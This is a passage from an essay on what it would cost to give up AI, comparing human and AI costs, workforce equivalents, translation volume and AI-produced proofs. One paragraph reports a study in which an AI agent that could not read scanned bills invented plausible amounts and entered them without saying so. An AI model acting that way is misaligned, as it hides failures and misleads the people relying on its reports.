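Some illustrative numbers reproduce both ends of that range. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, checking an AI draft takes a little under two, and 38.5 per cent of drafts are good enough. If the expert checks one draft and does the task from scratch whenever it fails, the average is about 6.2 hours, or 1.12 times faster than working alone. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, the average is about five hours, or 1.39 times faster. Better AI would raise these figures, but even if every draft passed, the expert would still have to check it, which Lijo calculates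 limits the gain to a factor of 3.6. These ratios compare time, but cost ratios should be similar when the expert's time makes up most of the cost.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and drafts from current models should pass checks more often. But the limit changes only if people check drafts faster or check less.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the cost of people and AI agents on the same computer-based tasks, such as analysing data and designing web pages. People charged an average of $24.79 a task, while an agent running on GPT-4o cost $0.94 and one running on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's. One agent that could not read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. If a person had to redo four tasks in ten, the average cost with the Claude agent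 would be $12.31, about half the human price, excluding the cost of finding the failures.

| Work | What the comparison counts | Human cost or time divided by AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks, leading models of 2025 | AI's output, unchecked | about 100 |
| Professional tasks, GPT-5 | Checking, and redoing what fails (time) | 1.12 to 1.39 |
| Professional tasks, GPT-5 | Checking, if nothing ever failed (time) | at most 3.6 |
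| Computer tasks, GPT-4o agent | AI's output, unchecked | 26 |
| Computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 agent | AI's output, unchecked | 10 |
| Computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 agent | Redoing four in ten, but no checking | 2 |

The ratios near 100 and near 1 describe much the same technology. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the difference formally by counting checking the result, and redoing it whenever the check finds an error, as part of the work of delegating a task. In that model, a person who is quick at the task but slow at checking may do better without AI.

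How much checking is worth paying for depends on what a mistake costs. Lijo proposes a measure called the break-even defect cost:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra undetected errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when fixing each extra error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03), or ten hours. The same system could therefore be cheaper than people for internal slides and more expensive for drug labels. Restricting AI in high-stakes work may cost less than the software's price suggests, because that price doesn't include the cost of fixing errors.

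People who trust AI too much will also underestimate what it costs. Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When they gave a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. People may behave differently, but Lijo's model predicts that over-trust makes them faster and less accurate too.

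Among UK firms that use AI, 84 per cent report at least some human input or review, so most pay for some checking. In other cases, the cost of correcting AI's work falls on people outside the team that used it, and that team may still record a saving. Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* reports a survey of 1,150 US workers in which 40 per cent had received poor AI-generated work in the past month that they or a colleague then had to redo.

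For some work, AI's cost can't yet be meaningfully compared with people's, because AI rarely does the work to the required standard. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that took professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, according to United Nations University. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them acceptably in late 2025, and under 5 per cent in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Newer models are much stronger, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee. People still do such work, so a society that gave up AI would not need to hand it back to them.

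### Falling prices and rising bills

The cost of AI is falling very fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the main result of a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who tracked the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The costs of electricity, computing power, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell as fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from MIT, estimated a fall of five to ten times a year on a wider range of benchmarks, including software engineering. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, so an average may be a poor guide to any particular task. Benchmark answers are also much easier to mark than a legal brief or a marketing plan.

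The effect of a 13-fold fall in AI's price depends heavily on whether anyone checks the work. The company that pays $20 for an AI translation of a contract, and would pay a translator $1,000, has a cost ratio of 50. If AI's price falls to $1.54 in a year, the ratio rises to about 650. But if a translator checks every AI translation for $200, the ratio rises only from 4.5 to 5.0. Cheaper AI therefore does little to raise the cost of going back as long as companies keep paying people to check. If they stop, that cost can grow more than tenfold in a year, and the cost index in the previous section would grow with it wherever AI's work is hard to replace.

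Some companies have found AI more expensive than their staff. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said that computing cost his team far more than its employees did (Axios, *AI can cost more than human workers now*, 2026). The chief executive of Swan AI, a start-up, wrote that the company's AI bill for one month was $113,000 for a team of four (Ashford, *What Happens When AI Costs More Than Workers?*, 2026). Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and, according to Fortune (2026), then capped spending at $1,500 a month for each employee.

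These bills don't show that AI costs more than people for the same work. Catanzaro's team researches deep learning, where much of the computing presumably goes into training and testing models, which no number of employees could do by hand. Swan AI's chief executive was boasting about his company's bill because he wants AI to do the work of a much larger company. Bills can also rise while prices fall if people buy enough extra AI, and Fortune reports that some employers had rewarded staff for using as much as they could.

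Bills on this scale are also rare. *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post, puts annual AI spending per engineer at $89,000 in the top 1 per cent of software companies, or 40 per cent of what a senior engineer costs, and at $137 in the median company. Uber's cap works out at $18,000 a year, about 8 per cent of a senior engineer's cost. Among UK businesses using AI, 27 per cent said they had spent nothing on it in 2024, perhaps because they used free tools or AI that came with other software.

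According to Fortune, MIT researchers estimated in 2024 that automation would be cheaper than human workers in only 23 per cent of the jobs in which vision is a central part of the work. If AI prices have since fallen at anything like their current rate, that share has probably grown a good deal.

### Why the motive does not settle the matter

If every firm had adopted AI purely to save money, that would show that each could choose between people and AI at the time, but not that it still can. Since then, a firm may have let its translators go, started selling in twenty more countries, or promised its customers overnight support. Some companies, including Klarna and Ford, have given work back to people, but they could still hire from a labour market in which most other firms were not trying to replace AI with people.

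A firm can also adopt AI for its quality and still be able to do without it. If a hospital buys software because it finds more tumours than the radiologists do, and later has to give it up, the radiologists can read the scans again. Patients would be worse off because some tumours would go unnoticed, but the hospital would keep the function even though the second step of the argument is false in its case.

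If nobody did a task before AI, no former workforce exists to take it back, even if people use AI for it only because it is cheap. Shahidi and colleagues think such work may matter more than replacing human intermediaries. For example, an AI agent can ask for many quotes at once, keep trying after repeated failures, and watch a market for weeks in case a better offer appears.

Losing such work may still cost little. Suppose a shop pays $5 for an agent to compare 200 suppliers and saves $400 on its stock. A person might need 100 hours to make the same comparison, at a cost of $3,000. If the shop gave up AI, it wouldn't pay a person $3,000 to save $400. The owner would go back to ringing five suppliers and would still find one, and the shop would lose at most the agent's net saving of $395. As with the social saving, pricing every search at $3,000 would overstate the loss.

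When AI makes a task easier, it can also create more work for other people. Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI has made job applications so easy to write that many employers now receive several times as many as in previous years. If an employer that adopted AI screening only to save on recruiters were the only one to give up AI, it would need far more recruiters than it used to have. If applicants gave it up too, the number of applications should fall, and the original number of recruiters might be enough. Returning the work to people could therefore be fairly cheap for the employer if everyone gave up AI, but might be unaffordable if only employers had to.

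## How many people it would take to do AI's work

An employer that gives up AI needs people as well as money, and there may not be enough people if every employer is hiring at once. Researchers have tried to express AI's capacity as a number of workers, and their results range from a hundred thousand to several billion, depending on what they count.

### From tokens to workers

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates how much human work OpenAI's hardware could do. The paper counts in digital workers. One digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches the work of one full-time employee on tasks AI can already do. The paper measures output in tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read and write.

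They estimated the number of tokens a day in two ways. The first used OpenAI's capacity for running its models, which was equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Dividing the computation those chips could do in a day by what GPT-5 needed for each token gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second used the number of messages ChatGPT was sending, which was probably about 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for other companies' software that uses the model, that makes 20 trillion. Their combined estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

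For people, they used the speed of thought, since employees think far more words than they write. At 380 words a minute for eight hours, one person gets through about 240,000 tokens a day. So

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This treats a GPT-5 token as worth the same as a token of human thought. In METR's tests, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would match only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining both methods, Epoch AI arrived at a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. In the summary line published with the estimate, the figure is "tens of millions", well above that median. A third method, which compares the chips' computing power with that of the human brain, gives only about 100,000.

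Tokens are a poor measure of work. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that one person at OpenAI uses 100 billion tokens a month. At 240,000 tokens a day per person, that would be the work of about 20,000 people, but nobody would hire that many to replace one employee's AI agents. Much of the total is probably repetition. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents on the model marketplace OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, and that the agents were mostly rereading text they had already processed. Token counts can also understate the work, because GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person would think while doing the same job.

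OpenAI's capacity has grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing to run models. That is 1.8 times the figure in the original estimate, which would raise the median from 7 million digital workers to about 13 million if nothing else changed. Newer chips and software also run agents more efficiently. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, which would turn 7 million digital workers into 32 million within a year.

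### Work for hundreds of millions of agents

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a larger estimate, covering the AI chips that manufacturers can ship from 2025 through 2027. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips factories can make. They converted the memory into a number of chips and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

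Stewart (2026) summarises the result in *The Epoch Brief* as 30 to 170 million agents running the most capable models. Each agent can work all 168 hours of the week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so together they would supply the hours of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would match the hours of 8 billion workers. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

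There may not be enough work for all these chips. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So customers would have to spend several times more than the trend implies, prices would have to fall, or many of the chips would sit idle or be used for something else. A glut is not certain, though, because Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

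These figures describe how much AI could run, but a society that gave up AI would only need people to take over the work AI was doing. An agent that nobody had found a use for would leave no work to take over. A freeze on new chips in 2026 would also prevent many of the agents from existing, so people would not have to replace them.

### Answering the chatbots' questions

Counting the messages people send to chatbots gives a closer estimate of the work AI does. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If a person needed five minutes to answer each one, a day's messages would take 208 million hours, or 26 million people working eight hours each.

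According to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, the latest volume OpenAI has disclosed is still 2.5 billion messages a day, but the true number must now be higher. ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so each sent an average of about 3.6 messages a day. At that rate, OpenAI's present 1.2 billion users, some of whom use its other products, would send about 4.3 billion. They may send more, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up. The table gives the number of people needed, in millions, under each assumption.

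| Messages a day | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each | 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion, as in mid-2025 | 5 | 26 | 78 |
| 4.3 billion, same use per person | 9 | 45 | 134 |
| 6.4 billion, 50% more per person | 13 | 67 | 200 |

Since people take weekends off and chatbots do not, the 45 million would really be 63 million.

The time a person would need to answer a request depends on the kind of request. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice makes up 28.1 per cent of requests, writing 21 per cent and coding 4.6 per cent. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that another fifth seek information. Suppose that looking something up takes a person three minutes, writing takes fifteen, coding takes an hour and everything else takes five. The average would be about nine minutes, and answering 4.3 billion messages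 would take 82 million people. Coding would take up 30 per cent of their time, though it makes up less than 5 per cent of requests.

Pictures could matter even more. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts images and other media at 7.8 per cent of messages. If each of those took an illustrator an hour, the average time per message would rise to more than thirteen minutes. But many messages are requests for small changes to the previous answer, and an illustrator who had just drawn the picture would not have to start again.

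### Translating the web by hand

Translation is easier to count, because translators already measure their work in words. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2018 that Google Translate handled 143 billion words a day. At 2,500 words a day each, that would take 57 million translators. The world has about 640,000 professional translators, according to an often repeated industry estimate. If they dropped all their other work, they could translate 1.6 billion words a day, or 1.1 per cent of Google Translate's total.

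Pichai's figure is old, and much translation has since moved to language models. But even a third of the volume would require 19 million translators, about thirty times as many as there are. Tripling the profession would still supply only about a tenth of the translators needed.

The 1.1 per cent could still include most of the translations that matter. Courts, hospitals, publishers and drug companies managed with human translators until recently. Most of the 143 billion words must be menus, product reviews, web pages and messages between acquaintances, which hardly anyone ever paid to have translated. If translators could choose the most valuable words first, a society without machine translation would lose nearly all of its translated text but a much smaller part of the value. However, translators would go to whoever paid most, so a migrant who needed help reading a letter from a landlord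 would be unlikely to get it.

### How much of the work people would pay for

Most chatbot use would also stop if users had to pay people to answer. AQA 63336, a British service launched in 2004, charged £1 to have a researcher answer any question sent by text message. At that price, a ChatGPT user who sends 3.6 messages a day would spend £109 a month. In early 2026, OpenAI had just over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, so only about one in eighteen paid anything.

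Only 32.2 per cent of consumer requests are for work, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). If people made only those requests, five-minute answers would need 14 million people instead of 45 million. But some personal requests are serious. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analysed 3.4 million conversations shared by a panel of Americans, found that health was the largest subject, at one conversation in ten. About one ChatGPT message in ten involves tutoring. People who ask about a lump or a maths exam may have no other help they can afford, and they could lose a lot even if they are unwilling to pay £1.

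For paid work, the time AI saves is a better guide to how many people would be needed to replace it than the number of messages. AI users in the Census Bureau's March 2026 survey saved a mean of about two hours a week, assuming that those who reported saving more than four hours saved six on average. If 40 to 80 million Americans use AI at work each week, they would need an extra 80 to 160 million hours a week to do the same work without it. That is equivalent to 2 to 4 million full-time workers, or between 1 and 3 per cent of the country's workforce.

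An economy could manage a recruitment drive that large, and existing staff could do some of the work by working longer hours. The estimate leaves out services that run without an employee, such as automated help desks, and relies on people's guesses about their time. AI use has also grown since March. Still, this estimate is the most relevant of these numbers to the four-step argument, because it counts only work that people are doing now and would still have to finish without AI.

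### Where there would be too few people

Even 2 million extra workers would need the right skills. The United States usually has several million unemployed people, but few of them can write software or read a scan. Training an American radiologist takes about thirteen years after high school. Without AI, people with health questions or in need of tutoring would go back to professions that are already short of staff. The World Health Organization projects a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, and UNESCO has estimated that schools need 44 million more teachers by then. People who used to do the work could return sooner than new workers could be trained, if they still have the skill.

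A shortage of workers also raises their pay. Suppose translators' pay has to rise by 1 per cent to bring in 1 per cent more translators. Doubling the workforce then requires doubling the pay, and existing translators will want the higher rate too, so employers pay four times as much for twice the work.

A service that received 4.3 billion messages a day would get about 50,000 each second. With 45 million employees, it would have 15 million on duty at any moment if demand never varied. Because demand does vary, it would need more people for the morning rush and would have to pay some of them to wait at quieter times. Extra staff also can't make every task faster. If an answer takes five minutes to write, the customer waits five minutes, even if other employees are free. That delay doesn't matter for an essay, but two people who share no language need an interpreter already present to hold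 a live conversation.

Ageing makes it harder to find people to do AI's work. Japan's population aged 15 to 64 has fallen from 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness projected that the European Union's workforce would be shrinking by nearly 2 million people a year by 2040. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries that age faster adopt more industrial robots. If the same is true of AI, some employers in those countries will have adopted it because they couldn't fill jobs. They could give up AI by paying enough to hire workers away from other companies, but those companies would then be short of workers.

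Work that firms can send abroad is less exposed to this. A firm in Osaka could hire programmers in Lagos or Bangalore, where there are many more young graduates. But if every rich country gave up AI together, they would all be hiring in the same places.

### The human computers

Large numbers of people once did calculations that machines do now. Until the 1940s "computer" was a job title, and governments and observatories ran offices of human computers.

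In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables, and divided the work among three groups. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas. A second group of seven or eight turned the formulas into columns of simple steps. Sixty to eighty human computers then filled in the columns, and most of them knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction. The Mathematical Tables Project, a relief programme that began in New York in 1938, similarly divided its work among as many as 450 people who had been unemployed, with separate groups for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

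These offices are an encouraging precedent for giving work back to people, because they recruited quickly, needed only a few experts, and produced good tables. But Prony could use people who knew little arithmetic because each step was the same for everyone and needed no knowledge of the whole. Answering a legal question or fixing a faulty program is much harder to break up in this way.

During the Second World War, the US Army employed around 200 people, mostly women, as "computers" who calculated the paths of shells by hand or with machines. According to Martin Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961), a 60-second trajectory took about 20 hours for a skilled person with a desk calculator, 15 minutes on a mechanical device called the differential analyser, and 30 seconds on ENIAC, the electronic computer that the Army unveiled in 1946. A gun's firing table needed roughly 3,000 trajectories, or 60,000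 hours of human work. A hundred people would have taken fifteen weeks to finish one, and ENIAC could have done it in 25 hours.

While it was calculating trajectories, ENIAC therefore did the work of 2,400 people. But the Army had never employed nearly that many. If it had given up ENIAC in 1946, it would have gone back to its 200 human computers, and the loss would have been a return to late firing tables. Estimates of digital workers can mislead in the same way, because they measure how much work a machine can do, not how many people an employer would hire without it. Weizenbaum was probably right that society could have done without the computer just after the war.

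This soon changed, because people found uses for computers that no office could have staffed. In 1922 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson imagined a theatre in which 64,000 human computers calculated the world's weather just fast enough to keep up with it. His own trial forecast covering six hours had taken him about six weeks and was badly wrong. In 1950 a team used ENIAC to forecast the weather a day ahead, and each forecast took about a day to compute. Forecasters now run far more detailed models several times a day, and airlines, farmers and emergency services plan around the results.

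The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that computing had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. With a cost ratio of that size, no wage would be low enough for human calculation to compete with computers on cost. A modern phone can do around a trillion operations a second. If all 8 billion people on Earth did one operation every ten seconds, together they would do less than a thousandth as many.

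AI runs on this kind of computing, but people would not have to reproduce the arithmetic to replace it. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts the training of a frontier model at about 10^26 operations. ENIAC, at 5,000 additions a second, would have needed more than 600 trillion years to perform that many. A human translator can work without doing any of those operations, but a weather service would still have to do its calculations because they are its function.

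## Results that people had not achieved without AI

Estimating how many people it would take to replace AI makes sense only for work that people can do, such as translating contracts. But in 2026 AI also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and hiring more mathematicians might not have helped.

If AI does things that people can't, the first step of the four-step argument is false for those things. How much that matters depends on why people had not already done them. People knew how to do some of them but found them too expensive, and did not know how to do others. The alternative to predicting protein shapes with AI was slow and costly laboratory work.

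### Proofs that hardly anyone would pay for

Developers usually check software by testing it. One common method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any makes it crash, but an untried input may still cause a crash. Formal verification removes this doubt by proving mathematically that the program behaves properly on every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

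Proofs that software is correct used to be extremely expensive. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. If a person-year costs $200,000, the work cost $4 million.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of free code that other programs rely on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details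 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs from Google's fuzzing project and rule out crashes and memory errors only for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of computer.

If each library had taken as much work as seL4, people would have needed 2,460 person-years and nearly $500 million. That estimate is probably far too high, because the seL4 proof shows that the program does everything its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. But even a tenth of that effort would have cost $49 million, which nobody had spent on the work.

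Experts could have verified any one of these libraries, so the work seems to fit the four-step argument. But suppose there are 1,000 libraries, and a proof costs $4 million if people write it and $20,000 if AI does. A proof is worth more than $4 million for five of the libraries and more than $20,000 for 300, so with AI, 300 get a proof. If society then gives up AI, people can still verify any one of the 300, but only five proofs are worth the price, and the other 295 libraries go without.

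As with the translations that a company would skip at $1,000 each, society would lose less than $4 million for each missing proof. But a proof can be worth more than customers are willing to pay, because open-source code is free. If 10,000 companies use a library and a proof is worth $1,000 to each, it is worth $10 million in total, yet no single company would spend $4 million on it. A government or an industry fund could pay people to verify the most important libraries, so giving up AI would not have to end this work entirely.

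A team of five would still need four years to do 20 person-years of work, and an actively maintained library would have changed many times by then.

AI has also made the proofs more necessary. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected people to verify much more software, both because verification would become cheaper and because AI was writing so much of the code that they would need to. AI is also good at finding weaknesses. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that checking and patching them had become the bottleneck. A society that gave up AI would have less machine-written code to secure, but attackers elsewhere might still use AI against it.

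### Theorems that had resisted mathematicians

People had not proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, even though the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis implies a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count.

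On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

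Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems too hard for computers to solve exactly. One such problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as finding the exact answer. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code" for its proof.

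In November OpenAI also released a proof produced by AI about the fastest way for a computer to multiply two large square tables of numbers, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). With the method taught in schools, doubling the width of the tables means eight times as much work. According to OpenAI's proof, the best possible method needs about 4.8 times as much. Many researchers had expected it to need only four times as much.

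These were the most famous of many results. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Forty-two per cent came with a complete computer-checked proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and fourteen others had needed repairs, which is not unusual for new mathematics.

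*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results in the previous decade, so AI was not mainly resolving conjectures that a single counterexample could refute.

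Counting mentions measures how famous a problem is, which is only loosely related to how hard or useful it is. The effect is also large under a very different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which uses language models to compare the importance of problems in pairs. OpenAI's October release included results on 90 of those 500 problems.

For most of these theorems, the cost ratio between people and AI is not meaningful, because before 2026 no amount of money could reliably buy a proof. The cost index treats this as work that people cannot do at any price, so the loss from giving up AI depends on how much the rest of the economy needs the work. So far it needs very little. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to emerge if mathematicians understand the ideas. A society that had given up AI in 2025 would have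 missed a great deal of knowledge, but probably no goods or services yet.

### How much of the work mathematicians did

The human share of these results varied widely, and nobody has a good way of expressing it as a percentage. At one extreme, OpenAI says that a single AI agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). People chose the problems and had written the mathematics that the model learned from.

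The Riemann proof took far more human work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the work took months and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. Marcus may be right, but the four-step argument depends more on whether Alpöge could have done it without Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis without AI since 1859, and Williams thinks the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written.

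Even the proofs that AI produced without guidance used human methods. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite technique that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the technique and two papers based on it appeared in AI solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". People already had every idea they needed to try the technique on those problems, but they may have lacked the time to try each known technique on each open problem.

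Attempting a problem with AI is now cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get 372 results, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 with failed attempts included. A university would pay about that much for a few days to a few weeks of a senior mathematician's time.

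If society gave up AI now, the theorems would remain true and people could still check them, because proof checkers don't use AI. Understanding them would be harder. Aaronson observed that almost no human had understood any of the October proofs when OpenAI released them, and Moshkovitz found one so badly written that she could not read it without AI's help. Without AI, a mathematician who wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true would have to work from 17 million lines of code. Some of the knowledge AI has produced might therefore be of little use to a society that had given AI up, at least until people rewrote it.

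### The shapes of 200 million proteins

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules, and what a protein does depends largely on how its chain folds. Biologists find the shape by experiment, for example by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, or by freezing the protein and photographing it with an electron microscope. In 2021 the developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting these shapes, wrote that a single structure could take months or years of painstaking work.

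The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures found by experiment, has collected roughly 250,000 in more than fifty years. The public AlphaFold database has more than 200 million predicted structures, about 800 times as many. Laboratories add around 15,000 structures to the archive each year, and at that rate they would take about 13,000 years to produce 200 million. The archive's managers have estimated that a structure costs $100,000 on average, so 200 million would cost $20 trillion.

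Nobody would determine all 200 million protein structures by experiment, because many of the proteins are close relatives of one another or belong to microbes that few people study. Human proteins give a fairer comparison. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), found that experiments had covered 17 per cent of the building blocks in human proteins, and that AlphaFold predicted the positions of 58 per cent with confidence. By that measure, AI roughly tripled what biologists knew, whereas counting all 200 million proteins gives a factor of 800.

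Predictions are also less reliable than experiments. In 2023, Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory data and found that many matched closely, but some with very high confidence scores were wrong in important ways. They recommended treating predictions as useful hypotheses. A drug company would still want to test a predicted structure experimentally before relying on it.

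AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, which no person or team can do accurately by studying the sequence alone. A country without it would have to determine the shapes in laboratories, which need microscopes and X-ray sources as well as staff, so it couldn't expand this work just by hiring. AlphaFold also depends on such laboratories, because it was trained on the structures they contributed to the Protein Data Bank.

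If societies gave up AI, biologists would still have AlphaFold's 200 million predictions, which anyone can download, but they would lose the ability to predict the shapes of new proteins they discover or design. They would probably lose this ability only in a broad withdrawal, since many proposals for restraint would allow narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold.

### How long people would have taken

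Defenders of restraint can reply that people would have reached many of these results eventually, so giving up AI would only delay them. Mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem without AI, for example, after more than 350 years.

Past progress suggests that the delay without AI would be long. If mathematicians resolved at most 31 of the 100 most-discussed problems between 1992 and 2025, they averaged at most about 0.9 a year. At that rate, the 32 problems resolved in 2026 would have taken about 35 years. At four a year, the previous record for a single year, they would have taken eight years.

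Those figures are for the whole group, and a particular problem could take much longer. A rate of 0.9 a year means each problem on the list had roughly a 1 per cent chance of being solved in any year. If that chance never changed, the average problem would take about a century to solve, and half would still be open after 69 years. But the problems AI solved may have been the ones people were closest to solving, in which case estimates based on the historical rate would overstate the delay.

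The Riemann hypothesis may turn out to be an example. When Levent Alpöge announced a proof produced with Claude, Alessandro Maria Masullo had already drafted a proof of more than 900 pages without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo himself says the draft has many problems and is far from ready. If Masullo can repair it, AI may have brought the result forward by only a few years. If he can't, nobody knows how long people would have needed without AI. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that a proof might come in 2050, but he meant an AI-assisted proof, so his forecast can't be used to estimate when people would have found one without AI.

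The delay is easier to estimate when people already know what to do. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. He and his colleagues expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude did it in 11 days, working largely on its own. Klowden and Tao's *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that such a translation takes people five to ten times as long as writing the original proof. Without AI, Buzzard's project would probably have finished some years later, with much the same result.

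Whether a delay matters depends on when people need the result. A theorem with no known use will be just as good in 2060. But a protein structure completed in 2040 cannot help a patient who needs a drug in 2030, and a proof about a program is useless if everyone has stopped using the program by the time the proof is ready.

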